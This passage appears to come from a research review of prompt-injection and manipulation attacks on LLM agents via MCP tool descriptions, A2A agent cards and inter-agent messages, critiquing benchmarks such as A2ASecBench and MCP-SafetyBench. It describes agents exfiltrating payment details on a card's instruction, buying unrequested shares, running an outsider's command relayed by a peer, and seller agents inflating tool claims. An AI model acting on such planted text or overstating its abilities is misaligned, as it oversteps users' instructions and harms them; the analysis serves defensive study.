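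Yang and colleagues found that Cursor's low rate came from a limit on repeated or sequential tool calls within one turn, not from the model detecting the attack. Their results still give Cursor a 93.3% refusal rate for this attack, so some of these "refusals" seem to be cases in which the application stopped the sequence. A reader who saw only the refusal rate would credit the model for the effect of a limit set by the host's developers.

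Host features can also create weaknesses. Cursor lets users define slash commands (short typed shortcuts), and an attack that imitated one of its built-in commands succeeded every time. The other two platforms had no such commands to imitate. Attacks on the connection between client and server, such as intercepting traffic, succeeded on all three platforms regardless of the model.

Most of the differences between platforms are harder to attribute because each platform ran a different model. Shaikh and Montaruli's test of the same Llama model in several frameworks is better evidence that the surrounding software matters. But not every design change has a large effect. Zong and colleagues found average ASRs of 49.8% for agents that plan all their steps in advance and 45.5% for agents that decide one step at a time, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

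Technical failures can make a model look more resistant than it is. When Yang and colleagues planted a command in a text file, the OpenAI setup had an ASR of 0% and a refusal rate of 0%. The model tried to carry out the command but failed because of file path errors, so the 0% ASR is not evidence that the model put its user first.

### Being chosen and being obeyed

Many of these attacks begin by getting the model to choose the malicious tool over a genuine one. If the user hasn't said which tool to use, choosing the wrong one doesn't break any instruction, but it may expose the model to instructions that conflict with the user's.

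In MSB, GPT-5 usually chose a malicious tool whose description praised it, but almost never followed instructions in such a tool's output. When the praised tool's parameters asked for the model's name, the attack succeeded 86.25% of the time, so GPT-5 must have chosen the tool in at least that share of trials. When a praised tool instead returned a message posing as the user, GPT-5 never followed it, and when the tool returned a false error message, GPT-5 followed it only 1.25% of the time.

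Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, studied how models choose tools when no instructions are planted. In August and September 2026, they gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, requests that several tools could carry out. They changed one part of the metadata at a time (the server name, tool name, description or parameter schema) and varied the order of the tools. They recorded which tool each model called but didn't run the tool.

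They estimated the effects with a conditional logit model, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model but allows more than two options and includes each tool's position. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if tool *i* has the version of the metadata under test and 0 otherwise. The probability that the model chooses tool *i* is

P(*i*) = e<sup>β*x<sub>i</sub>* + γ<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>β*x<sub>j</sub>* + γ<sub>j</sub></sup>

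where β is the effect of the metadata and γ<sub>i</sub> is the effect of being in position *i*.

Parameter schemas had the largest and most consistent effects. In an email task where every part of the metadata varied, GPT-5.4 mini's β for the more common schema was 3.92. If two tools were otherwise alike and position had no effect, the model would choose the one with that schema 98% of the time. The well-estimated position effects ranged from 0.71 to 2.46. If the largest of these favored the other tool, the model would still choose the tool with the more common schema about 81% of the time, since 3.92 − 2.46 = 1.46.

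Small wording changes affected how often models chose a tool because the changes altered what the tool seemed to need. Renaming an email tool's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut its selection rate to between 1% and 10%, whereas "receiver" left it between 35% and 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" sounds like an identifier rather than an email address. When two order-placing tools differed only in their names, each of the five models chose the first one listed in at least 92% of trials. But when a user asked to copy someone on an email, every model chose the tool that had a field for it, even if that tool was listed second.

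Every tool could do the basic task, so none of these choices conflicted with the user's instructions. But they show that an attacker could often get a model to call their tool by using ordinary-looking metadata that contained no commands. A similar problem arises when an orchestrator chooses among agent cards.

In their WebMCP experiments, Lee and colleagues measured the effect of a tool's wording separately from the effect of its presence. No model called the tool when its description was neutral, but models called it in 59% of runs when the description presented it as a required step. These results don't contradict the selection study, because every tool in that study could do the user's task, while the neutral tool here offered only to process data and the task didn't need it.

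Lee and colleagues also tested attacks in which a script on a web page gave a malicious tool the same name as a legitimate one. The attack succeeded in every run if the malicious tool registered first, and in 94% of runs if the script replaced the legitimate tool later but before the model used it. These attacks didn't require the model to be persuaded by the malicious tool's text or to obey it, because the agents were trying to call the legitimate tool. The agents completed the user's task in only 17% or 18% of runs, compared with 81% when the attack relied on a persuasive description.

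Name replacement worked about equally well on older and newer models, as one would expect if the model can't detect the difference. The results for descriptions are more mixed, and the averages are somewhat misleading because only the newer group includes Gemini 2.5 Flash. For instructions hidden in a very long description, the average ASR is 36% in both groups. Without Gemini, it falls from 36% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 17.5% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For businesslike names, the ASR fell from 75% to 55% for the GPT models but rose from 30% to 50% for the Claude models.

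A persuasive description succeeded in 82% of runs when the script added it before the agent had handled any sensitive information, but in only 28% when the script added it just before the final step. The evidence on labelling a tool as read-only is contradictory. The label alone produced an attack success rate of 87% in one experiment but only 6% in another, which used differently named tools. The tool's name may have contributed to the higher rate.

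An agent can obey an attacker's instruction without the attack succeeding. Lee and colleagues tested two defences, one that blocked tools that reused another tool's name and one that limited what data third-party tools could receive. The attack success rate fell to 0% because no data reached the attacker, but the agents still called the targeted tool in most attempts.

### Which attacks oppose a principal's instructions

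Few of these attacks require a model to choose between its user and a tool. The table sorts the main types by what the model would have to do.

| What the attack involves | Main attack types | Conflict with a principal? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a value the user gave | Zong and colleagues: parameter poisoning | Yes, directly |
| Putting the user's task aside for a new one | Zhang and colleagues: user impersonation | Partly, since the model could return to the task |
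| Adding an unrequested action | Zhang and colleagues: prompt injection, false error, retrieval injection; Zong and colleagues: command injection, function return injection; Lee and colleagues: required-step descriptions | Only if the user's request implicitly forbids the action |
| Filling in an unnecessary field | Zhang and colleagues: out-of-scope parameter | Only if the user or developer wanted the information kept private |
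| Winning the choice between tools | Zhang and colleagues: name collision, preference manipulation, tool transfer; Yang and colleagues: tool poisoning, name squatting | No, unless a principal chose the tool |
| Changing messages or tools out of the model's sight | Zong and colleagues: host-side attacks; Yang and colleagues: traffic interception; Lee and colleagues: name replacement | None that the model can see |
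| Asking through the user's own message | Zong and colleagues: most user-side attacks; Yang and colleagues: prompt injection | Not between the user and an attacker's tool text |

Kariyappa and Suh's wider definition treats any unauthorised action as a conflict, so it would also include the unrequested actions. Attack labels aren't enough to decide what counts as a conflict, because the same name can cover different attacks. Yang and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean writing a tool description that fits the user's request so closely that the model chooses the malicious tool. This attack succeeded in every trial on all three platforms, but it measures tool selection rather than obedience.

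Their "prompt injection" test reverses the usual conflict. The user tells the model to ignore a tool's description and reveal a credential, and a model that does so counts as compromised. Claude Desktop refused every time, while Cursor always complied. These results measure precedence only if we know whose rule the description contains. Claude's refusal would be right if the developer wrote the description as a security rule. But if the description came from a stranger's server, Cursor's model would have been right to put the user first, apart from any separate rule about credentials.

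The data exfiltration test in the same benchmark has a similar problem. All three platforms revealed their full list of tools in every trial, but the user's prompt had told them that the field needed the list. Without that instruction, their responses varied.

Parameter poisoning is the clearest test of precedence in this group. In one case, a user asks about Johnson & Johnson's shares and the poisoned tool description changes the company to Tesla. Parameter poisoning succeeded in about 19% of cases on average, ranging from 0% to 27.8% across models. Wang and colleagues found a much higher rate, 46.7%, for parameter tampering in MCPTox, but the two benchmarks tested different sets of models and worded their attacks differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested in both. No parameter poisoning attack succeeded against it in MCP-SafetyBench, but the success rate against it in MCPTox depended heavily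 on the wording. The MCP-SafetyBench rates are consistent with only 18 cases per model, which would be too few to show that Claude's score would stay at zero if the wording changed.

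## Experiments with A2A agent cards

An orchestrator reads agent cards to decide which remote agent gets a task, so a hostile card can do damage before its owner receives any work. Suppose a user wants a flight, and a genuine remote agent called Northair sells tickets. An attacker could publish a card that looks like Northair's but has a different address. They could also publish a card under their own name that claims the lowest fares. Or they could write an instruction into the card, such as to send the traveller's payment details to a certain address before handing over the booking.

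Only the instruction directly tests precedence. The look-alike and the boast contain false information, and a model that believes it may be trying to do what its user asked. If the user has said to book through Northair, the boast also tests precedence, because a model that then picks the boastful agent has put that agent's claims about itself above its user's choice. The look-alike still doesn't test precedence in that case, since a model that picks it presumably takes the card for Northair's.

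*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) divides hostile cards more finely, into ten types, and also separates explicit instructions from inflated rankings and false skills. Most of the published experiments have tested look-alike cards and exaggerated claims.

### Six attacks on A2A sample systems

A2ASecBench is the main security benchmark for A2A. Li and colleagues built their test system from the A2A project's official sample code, with a host agent that orchestrates three remote agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash. They adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance by changing the prompts, tools and agent cards. Five of the six attacks have 100 test cases in each domain. The sixth, capability cloaking, uses the benchmark's ordinary tasks instead.

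The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for travel, healthcare and finance in that order, or a single figure where all three are the same.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What counts as success | ASR | ASR with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Publishes near-copies of a genuine card | The model picks a near-copy | 0.820, 0.816, 0.828 | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Runs an agent that does things its card doesn't mention | The system doesn't notice | 1.00 | Not tested |
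| Half-open task flooding | Sends many requests that leave tasks waiting for more input | Waiting tasks exceed a set limit and disrupt the service | 1.00 | 0.91, 0.85, 0.90 |
| Cycle overflow | Asks two agents to keep refining each other's results | The system times out or keeps rerouting the task | 1.00 | 0.66, 0.73, 0.70 |
| Agent-side request forgery | Sends a link to a remote agent's internal resources | A marker string from those resources comes back | 1.00 | 0.37, 0.23, 0.48 |
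| Artifact-triggered script injection | Returns a document containing a script | The document reaches the client agent with its marker string | 1.00 | 0.94, 0.93, 0.91 |

The last four attacks mainly expose weaknesses in system design. One flooding request is for cheap hotels in Bangkok, with no dates given. A model that asks for the dates is behaving well, but the system lets one client leave any number of tasks waiting. In cycle overflow, the user tells the model to keep adjusting flights to fit hotels and hotels to fit flights until the result is optimal. A model that keeps going is obeying its user, and a cap on steps would end the loop.

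In agent-side request forgery, the attacker is also the user, and the remote agent fetches an address that its network permissions should have blocked. In all three cases the hostile text arrives as the user's request, so it doesn't conflict with text from another agent. Script injection, by contrast, starts with a malicious remote agent, but the damage depends on how the user's browser displays the document. Li and colleagues count the attack as successful once the document reaches the client, whether or not the script runs.

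A more careful model could still help. Li and colleagues suggest telling the host agent to reject internal addresses and strip scripts from documents. But a host that skips these precautions when nobody has told it to take them hasn't ranked anyone's instructions wrongly.

Capability cloaking depends more on the model's judgment. The cloaked agent has instructions to make up its answers, inflate every number by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and add a banner declaring that all the data is fabricated. A host that accepts these answers has missed an obvious warning. With one cloaked agent in the system, performance on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare, and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. Because the cloaked agent doesn't tell the host to do anything, this is a failure to notice bad information.

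Li and colleagues then placed NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for filtering what enters and leaves an AI application, between the user and the system. It worked best against request forgery, which they attribute to internal addresses having an obvious pattern. A request for a cheap hotel has no such pattern, and flooding still succeeded at least 85% of the time. They didn't test the guardrail on spoofing or cloaking, so the results don't show whether it would stop a hostile card. A filter at the user's end wouldn't normally see the cards, because the host fetches them from elsewhere.

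The attacks also worked outside A2A. All six succeeded at least 98% of the time on a system using the Agent Network Protocol, a rival standard. Cycle overflow, request forgery and script injection succeeded every time on a system built with LangGraph, a framework without agent discovery. This fits the view that most of these weaknesses come from how developers build multi-agent systems and have little to do with how a model treats agent cards.

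### Spoofing and the chance baseline

An ASR of 0.82 for card spoofing sounds as if models are easily fooled. But a model that picks at random from one genuine card and *k* false ones will pick a false one with probability

P(false card) = *k* / (*k* + 1)

With ten false cards and one genuine card, random choice fails 10 times in 11, or 90.9% of the time. The reported failure rate, averaged over five models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1, is 0.82. The models therefore found the genuine card about 18% of the time, roughly twice as often as they would have by guessing. (The selection prompt mentions only ten cards in all, and the appendix lists nine alterations, which would put the random failure rate at 90%.)

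Li and colleagues also varied the number of false cards and found that the attack success rate rose as they added more. They interpret this as a sign that a few look-alike cards are enough to make discovery fail, but choosing among the cards at random would produce most of the same rise.

| False cards | ASR from random choice | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 76% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 87% |
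| 7 | 87.5% | 95% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 82% in the main test, 99% in a ranking test |

The 95% and 99% figures are above chance, so a model may sometimes have preferred the altered cards. The order of the cards could also explain them, since models in the tool-selection study by Li, Qiao and Gao favored the first tool listed when two differed only in name. A similar bias would push the ASR above chance if the genuine card was usually late in the list, and below chance if it was usually early.

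The instructions to the model are a more basic problem. In the standard selection prompt, the model's task is to pick a card with the skills that the task needs, and authenticity isn't mentioned. The false cards have those skills too, so a model that picks one has followed its instructions. Four of the nine alterations replace a single letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same, and another raises the version number, as an ordinary update would.

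Only one of the nine alterations changes the agent's main address. If the model picked any of the other eight, the host would still send the task to the genuine agent's address. Many of the recorded successes may therefore be choices that would not have sent the task to an attacker.

Li and colleagues wrote a second prompt that warns of near-duplicates, lists seven security checks and lets the model answer that no card qualifies. In this prompt the developer does ask for an authentic card, so comparing the two prompts would show whether models can act on that request, but the published results don't separate them. The model also can't perform some of the checks from a card's text alone, such as confirming that a website has a valid security certificate.

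*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026), a study of registries where agents find reusable skills, avoids the baseline problem with a simpler design. It offered agents two versions of the same skill, the original and one with a rewritten description. The agents picked the altered version 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of a false identity more clearly. The study didn't use A2A cards, but it tested recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, as orchestrators that could consult four subagents. One subagent had a harmful goal and the other three were on the user's side. The orchestrator saw a label for each subagent, such as whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers could change this label without changing the model. Swapping the family labels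 nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the harmful subagent's response.

When another subagent contradicted that response, the orchestrator still acted on it 72.0% of the time on average across 16 combinations of model and software, with rates ranging from 48% to 100%. Mao and colleagues count only 760 runs, out of 27,826 valid ones, in which the harmful subagent kept its influence after being contradicted. The results suggest that an orchestrator's trust in a subagent depends heavily on who the subagent appears to be. They don't show that the orchestrator would disobey its user, because the labels contained no instructions and the user hadn't chosen a subagent.

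### Overstated skills

A2A gives an orchestrator little help in judging an agent's claims about its skills. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that an agent card lists skills but has no field for how often the agent performs them correctly. A reliable agent and an overconfident one can therefore publish the same card.

Overstatement doesn't require an attacker, either. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents that sold tools rewrote their tools' descriptions over many rounds. Their prompt mentioned neither rivals nor honesty. All five models that played the sellers added claims about data that the tool returned for fewer than half of the targets.

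*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) estimated how much harm such claims could do. In a simulation, three of ten agents inflated their quality scores, and a router always chose the agent with the highest reported score. The three received all the work, and average quality was 0.55, compared with 0.68 for random choice. Routing by reported scores was worse than random choice in only 10 of 36 variations, mostly those with many dishonest agents and large exaggerations. In a small check with Claude models on 10 tasks, routing by reported scores also did worse, averaging 8.90 out of 10 compared with 9.30 for random choice. Because the router followed a fixed rule, these results show the harm that false claims can do once a system relies on them, but not whether a model reading a card would believe them.

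In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) had models read the agent cards. They took the agent-selection step from an A2A sample system and sent 106 requests to book plane tickets to GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, along with a list of cards that included two versions of an airline ticketing agent's card. They recorded which address the model chose.

| Difference between the two cards | Version the models preferred | How often they chose it |
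|---|---|---|
| One name was three times as long, with the same meaning | The shorter name | 96.7% |
| One description repeated the same text three times | The longer description | 89.6% |
| One description was positive and the other negative | The positive description | About 98% |
| The descriptions were similar in tone | The slightly more positive description | 84% |

The result for repeated descriptions is the most striking, because the extra text contained no new information. The other 10.4% of choices all went to the system's orchestrator agent, so neither model ever picked the ticketing agent with the ordinary description. The preference for a positive description over a negative one is less worrying, because a person choosing a travel agent would also avoid one whose own advertisement was negative.

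Qiao and colleagues don't report testing two identical cards or swapping the order of the cards, so position may have affected the exact percentages. But it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The models mostly rejected the card with the lengthened name and mostly chose the one with the lengthened description. If the altered card was in the same position both times, a fixed preference for one position would have led the models to choose the altered card both times or reject it both times.

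Selection among tools is also easy to influence. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) raised selection rates from about 20% to as much as 81% by editing tools' names and descriptions. Qiao and colleagues call their attack "Agent Card Injection", but they describe changes only to the cards' length and tone. None of the cards told the model what to do, and the user had asked only for a ticket. Either version of the ticketing agent would have satisfied that request, so the model's preference between them doesn't show whether it puts its principals' instructions above text in the cards.

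### Instructions inside cards

Two security companies have published demonstrations in which an agent card contains instructions. Each describes a single case, without naming the model or reporting repeated trials.

In LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a consultant on the company's SpiderLabs team set up a host agent and four dummy remote agents. One repeated the user's words, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth was a rogue agent, whose card contained a claim that it could do everything well and a request to choose it for every task. Under its system prompt, the host had to use the most appropriate agent, judging by the cards. When the user asked for the value of one British pound in US dollars, the model chose the rogue agent.

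This is closer to a test of precedence than anything in A2ASecBench, because the developer had asked for the most appropriate agent and the card contained a request to choose the rogue agent regardless. In its written reasoning, the model identified the currency converter as the most appropriate choice before settling on the rogue agent, citing the rogue's supposed general superiority and priority. The model may have obeyed the card's request, or it may have believed the card's boast of superiority and thought it was following the developer. Testing one card with only the boast and another with only the request would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

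Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, from March 2026, describes a more damaging attack. A user asks a host agent to book a hotel and supplies a name, a destination, dates and payment card details. The host has downloaded the remote agents' cards, and it gives the model their full text, the user's request and a list of tools, one of which can send data to any web address. The description in the hotel agent's card contains instructions to send the booking details to an outside address. The model planned to send the details there first and then passed the booking to the hotel agent as usual.

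As with the copy of Ana's email, the model could obey both the user and the planted instruction, so the demonstration doesn't show which it would put first. It does show that an agent card can affect more than the choice of agent, because the attack would have worked just as well if only one hotel agent had been available. The attack also depended on the host's design. A host whose tools could reach only approved addresses would have blocked the transfer regardless of the model's plan. Keysight has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells a product that simulates this attack, but the mechanism is plausible and closely resembles tool poisoning.

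Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar studied manipulated cards more systematically in a 2026 conference paper. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, the paper used a controlled testbed to show that such cards can redirect orchestrators to an attacker's address, and it also evaluated ways to detect them. A card could cause redirection by imitating another agent's card, exaggerating its own agent's abilities or giving the orchestrator an instruction. Redirection is evidence about whose instructions the orchestrator puts first only if the orchestrator had been instructed to go elsewhere and recognised that it was doing something different.

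Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested whether nine models, acting as security checkers, could recognise hostile cards. Most models detected embedded instructions more reliably than inflated rankings. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, caught all 60 of the real cards to which the researchers had added instructions, but only 75% of those with inflated rankings. The study measured only recognition and had no orchestrator that could obey or refuse the instructions. An orchestrator may still follow an instruction it recognises as hostile, as Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did in tool-poisoning tests.

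### The missing experiment

None of these published results sets an instruction in a card directly against a user's or developer's instruction, with control cases, on current models. The experiment would not be hard to design. In the flight example, the orchestrator could make only one booking and would have to choose between Northair and an equally capable rival.

| What the rival's card contains | User names no agent | User asks for Northair |
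|---|---|---|
| A plain description | How often the model picks the rival anyway | How often the model fails to follow the user without any attack |
| A boast | How much the boast helps the rival | Whether a boast can outweigh the user's choice |
| An instruction to give the rival every booking | How much the instruction helps when nobody opposes it | Whether the card's instruction outranks the user's |

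Suppose that, when the user asks for Northair, the model picks the rival in 2% of trials with the plain card, 10% with the boast and 40% with the instruction. The instruction then raises the rate by about 30 percentage points more than the boast does. A researcher who tested only the card with the instruction might attribute all 40% to obedience. The boast and the instruction would need to be similar in length and tone, because Qiao and colleagues found that length and tone can each affect the choice.

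In a second version, the developer would use the system prompt to restrict bookings to Northair. This matters because an orchestrator's developer will often have approved certain agents in advance, while a user may not know which agents exist. If a model followed the developer's restriction but not the user's, card instructions would be most dangerous in products that let the user choose the agent.

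Researchers would also have to vary the cards' role label and position, since either could change the outcome. Scoring should separate trials where the model picks the rival from trials where it asks the user or books nothing.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents buy and sell, was designed partly to compare persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection across models. That comparison is close to the rows of the table, but it is meant to show which tactic distorts the market most. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues have produced some of the material for the columns. They took 60 harmless cards already in public use and made versions of each with an embedded instruction, an inflated ranking and a false skill. Giving those cards to an orchestrator whose user had already chosen an agent would supply most of the missing comparison.

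## Experiments with messages passed between agents

The messages an orchestrator exchanges with a remote agent are harder to rank by authority than tool descriptions, because a message may carry instructions from the user or from a stranger, and its wording may not show which. A tool description comes from whoever runs the MCP server and is meant to explain a tool.

Suppose a user asks for a flight on Northair and sets a limit of €300. The orchestrator passes both to a booking agent, a subagent in the same system that can make payments. The booking agent contacts Northair's remote agent, which replies that the last seat costs €360 and asks the booking agent to raise the limit. The price may well be correct, and no one is attacking the system.

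The booking agent now has two messages from other agents. The orchestrator's message carries the user's authority because the user gave the orchestrator the task and the limit. Northair's agent has no authority over the user's money, so its request is only information, and the booking agent should report the price to the orchestrator and wait for a reply. If the orchestrator replies that €360 is fine, the booking agent should normally accept this, even though Northair's agent could have sent the same words. Anthropic's constitution distinguishes the two senders by their role in the exchange, while OpenAI's Model Spec distinguishes them by the label on the text. Neither approach helps if the booking agent's software puts both messages under the same label and leaves out who sent them.

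### One harmful command by three routes

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models treat a request differently when it comes from another agent. The request was to run a command that would give an outsider control of the computer, and it reached the model by one of three routes. In the direct route, the user's message contained the command. In the retrieval route, the command was hidden in a document that the model consulted to answer an ordinary question. In the peer route, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, which could run it.

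The paper's first version, from July 2025, and its current version report very different results.

| Route | Models that ran the command, first version | Models that ran the command, current version | Attempts in which it ran, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41.2% of 17 | 94.4% of 18 | About 74% |
| Retrieval | 52.9% of 17 | 83.3% of 18 | About 58% |
| Peer | 82.4% of 17 | 100% of 18 | About 81% |

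The first version gives one outcome for each model and route. For the current version, the researchers tried six prompts on each route and counted a model as vulnerable if any of them worked, so a model that ran the command once in six attempts counts the same as one that ran it every time. The last column is more informative because it counts single attempts. There, the peer route is only about 7 percentage points above the direct one, whereas the gap between models in the first version was 41 points. Retrieval also ranked as more dangerous than a direct request in the first version, but ranks as less dangerous in the current one.

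The peer effect was larger in some of the models that usually refused the user. Claude 4 Opus ran the command in two of six attempts when the user asked and five of six when a peer did. Llama 4 went from none to four. But GPT-4o ran it four times in both cases, and Llama 3.3 ran it six times for the user and five for a peer. In the first version, Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed the user and refused the peer.

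Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, and the first version of their paper describes trust between agents as the only factor that could explain the difference. However, the test doesn't isolate that factor. The second agent's system prompt said that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations, so its developer had told it to expect and act on such requests. In the first version, the direct prompt asked the model to check the text for anything malicious before running it, which presumably made the model more cautious. The wording could also change before it reached the second agent. In one published example, that agent received only the command, without the urgent and oddly spelled message that surrounded it in other tests. Any of these differences could make a model more likely to comply, even if it had no special trust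 in other agents.

A further test on three models also counts against the idea that models generally trust their peers. When the researchers replaced the command tool with one that could only test a network connection, the direct and retrieval attacks still worked, but the peer attack failed every time. The second agent took the network address it needed from the message and ignored the rest. With a more flexible file-search tool, the peer attack worked again on all three models. An agent's response to a peer's message seems to depend a good deal on its tools.

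### Separating the sender from the message

An experiment can isolate trust in peers by keeping the message fixed and changing only its stated source. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) does this with wrong answers to factual questions. The researchers picked questions that a model could answer correctly unaided, then showed it a draft with a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini switched to the wrong answer 26.6% of the time when the draft came from "a teammate", 25.0% when it came from "an unverified tool" and 28.1% when it had no stated source. Without a draft, it got 1.6% of the questions wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 switched less often, but the stated source made just as little difference (15.6%, 12.5% and 15.6%, in the same order).

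With 64 questions in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the label, but a large one seems unlikely for these two models. Adding a sentence saying that the evidence took precedence over the teammate's draft hardly helped either, since GPT-4o-mini still switched 25.0% of the time. The models apparently gave weight to the draft because it was there, whoever had written it. A wrong answer isn't an instruction, though, and a model might care more about the source of an instruction.

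The sender matters in some other settings. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also separated the content of advice from its source and found that models gave more weight to human experts than to other language models. Lupinacci and colleagues describe the opposite preference, although a label such as "expert" indicates that the source is competent as well as human.

More recent models may also be warier of their peers. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave agents impossible tasks, some with a forged authorisation and some with information that other agents had already broken a rule. The Fable model didn't treat the other agents' rule-breaking as permission, and the Sol model largely disregarded it. Sol made a protected edit in none of seven episodes with narrowly defined tools and in two of seven with open-ended ones. The paper treats this difference only as an association, because the numbers are tiny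 and the open-ended tools also made editing easier.

### Displayed identity and delegated authority

An orchestrator must also decide how much authority to give each subagent. Mao and colleagues divide this authority into four parts: who receives the work, who checks it, whose advice the orchestrator adopts and who carries it out. In their experiments, the orchestrator could consult one harmful subagent and three loyal ones. It couldn't change any files itself, so every change went through a subagent it had authorised.

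Reversing the labels that marked which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family had a larger effect on whether the orchestrator obtained the harmful subagent's response than on whether that response determined the system's final action. The orchestrator obtained the response in 74.6% of tasks with reversed labels, up from 25.9% with true ones. It gave the harmful subagent part of the work in 77.7% of tasks, up from 62.3%, and that subagent's response determined the final action in 25.3%, up from 18.1%.

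Even the early effect may not come entirely from the labels. Each of the 30 scenarios has 63 tasks, one for every combination of seven identity displays, three goals for the harmful subagent and three rules on how many subagents to consult. Because each combination has only one task, it can't be tested with all four line-ups of subagents. In one published example, the true labels went with a mixed line-up, while the reversed labels went with four subagents from the orchestrator's own family, all displayed as outsiders. Since those four subagents shared the same label, the label can't explain why the orchestrator picked the harmful one.

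Requiring the orchestrator to consult all four subagents cut the share of tasks in which it adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but cut the share in which the risk spread by only five percentage points. The timing of the orchestrator's self-correction mattered more. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards.

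Proving that the labels were genuine didn't help either. In a follow-up with MiniMax-M3 as orchestrator, attested identities were associated with higher final harm scores in all three software setups, though in one the score rose only from 16.7 to 16.9. Hiding the labels improved most of the other measures, but harm scores were slightly higher in two of the three setups. The harm scores are too mixed to show that attestation is dangerous, but they are consistent with the distinction between a valid message and an authorised one, since proving a subagent's identity doesn't establish its permissions.

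### Manipulation during an A2A session

A remote agent can send several messages while a task is open, and adapt each to the last reply. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated two such attacks over A2A and called the technique agent session smuggling. A financial assistant asked a remote research agent for market news on its user's behalf. Before answering, the remote agent asked the assistant a series of harmless-looking questions, and the assistant gradually disclosed its system instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other demonstration, the remote agent added some supposed processing requirements, and the assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. The user would normally have seen only the news summary.

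Unit 42 demonstrated the attack but gave no success rate. It had not seen the attack in real use and found no flaw in A2A itself. It argues that A2A is more exposed than MCP because a remote agent can remember the session and change its approach. That is plausible, but the demonstrations don't show that the extra turns made a difference, because nobody sent the assistant the same requests in a single message for comparison.

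The experiments show why messages between agents are hard to judge. A2A lets a remote agent pause a task and ask for more input, so the assistant can't refuse every question and has to decide whether the task needs each answer. The share purchase clearly goes beyond the user's request for news, but the user hadn't forbidden it, and the assistant could buy the shares and still supply the news. If the user had said "don't trade today", the experiment would have tested whether the assistant put the user's instructions above the remote agent's.

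### How far an attack spreads

*Agent-Canary-Mas* tests what happens after a bad message arrives. Liu and colleagues ran 975 pairs of malicious and benign tasks, with 325 pairs each for A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS). In ANP, agents find and call each other through a decentralised identity system, while in BCS a central coordinator routes the messages. The pairs for each protocol covered healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel, and each task had 3 to 11 participants. The researchers repeated the suite with three models (MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra), using the same model for every agent in a run.

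The attacker is an ordinary participant with valid credentials that controls only its own descriptions and messages. In one finance task, a coordinator needs to know whether a batch of payments has approval, and the attacker's description leads it to consult the wrong service. This is a local success for the attacker, but a payment operator still has to act on the answer, and may either mark the batch as ready or check the records and hold it.

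The study therefore reports two rates. The attack success rate (ASR) counts local successes. The protocol-to-task consequence rate (PTCR) is the share of those that went on to do verified harm:

PTCR = *N*<sub>local success and harm</sub> / *N*<sub>local success</sub>

The table shows the ASR and then the PTCR, with the range across the three models.

| What the attacker exploits | A2A | ANP | BCS |
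|---|---|---|---|
| Who an agent is | 98–100%, 85–88% | 78–98%, 60–100% | 78–98%, 81–100% |
| What an agent can do | 97–100%, 81–83% | 100%, 92–100% | 91–100%, 87–100% |
| Where messages go | 97–100%, 73–75% | 57–67%, 93–100% | 48–67%, 100% |
| What a message's content may authorise | 98–100%, 89–92% | 89–97%, 7–19% | 79–100%, 48–99% |
| Whether an old message or record still applies | 98–100%, 87–90% | 100%, 43–100% | 48–88%, 93–95% |

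An attack can have a high ASR but rarely do harm. With GLM-5.2 on ANP, attacks through message content succeeded locally 97.3% of the time, but only 7.1% of those successes did harm, so about 7% of all runs ended in harm. With GPT-5.6 Terra on BCS, attacks on routing succeeded only 48.3% of the time, but every success did harm, so these attacks did harm more often despite their lower ASR.

Liu and colleagues found that later agents stopped many attacks by rechecking the task's constraints or refusing to act without evidence, and sometimes by writing scripts to verify a claim. PTCR also varied by model, averaging 87.9% for GLM-5.2, 80.2% for MiniMax-M3 and 76.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

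Attacks through message content come closest to testing whether models put their principals' instructions above delivered text. Of the attacks of this kind that succeeded locally, about nine in ten did harm on A2A, but fewer than one in five did on ANP. The researchers suggest that this is because ANP authenticates the sender without giving its message authority over the task. But they also say that A2A's signatures don't confer that authority. The tasks may explain the difference better. The researchers wrote them around each protocol's own kinds of message, so the attacks on A2A and ANP may not have been equally persuasive.

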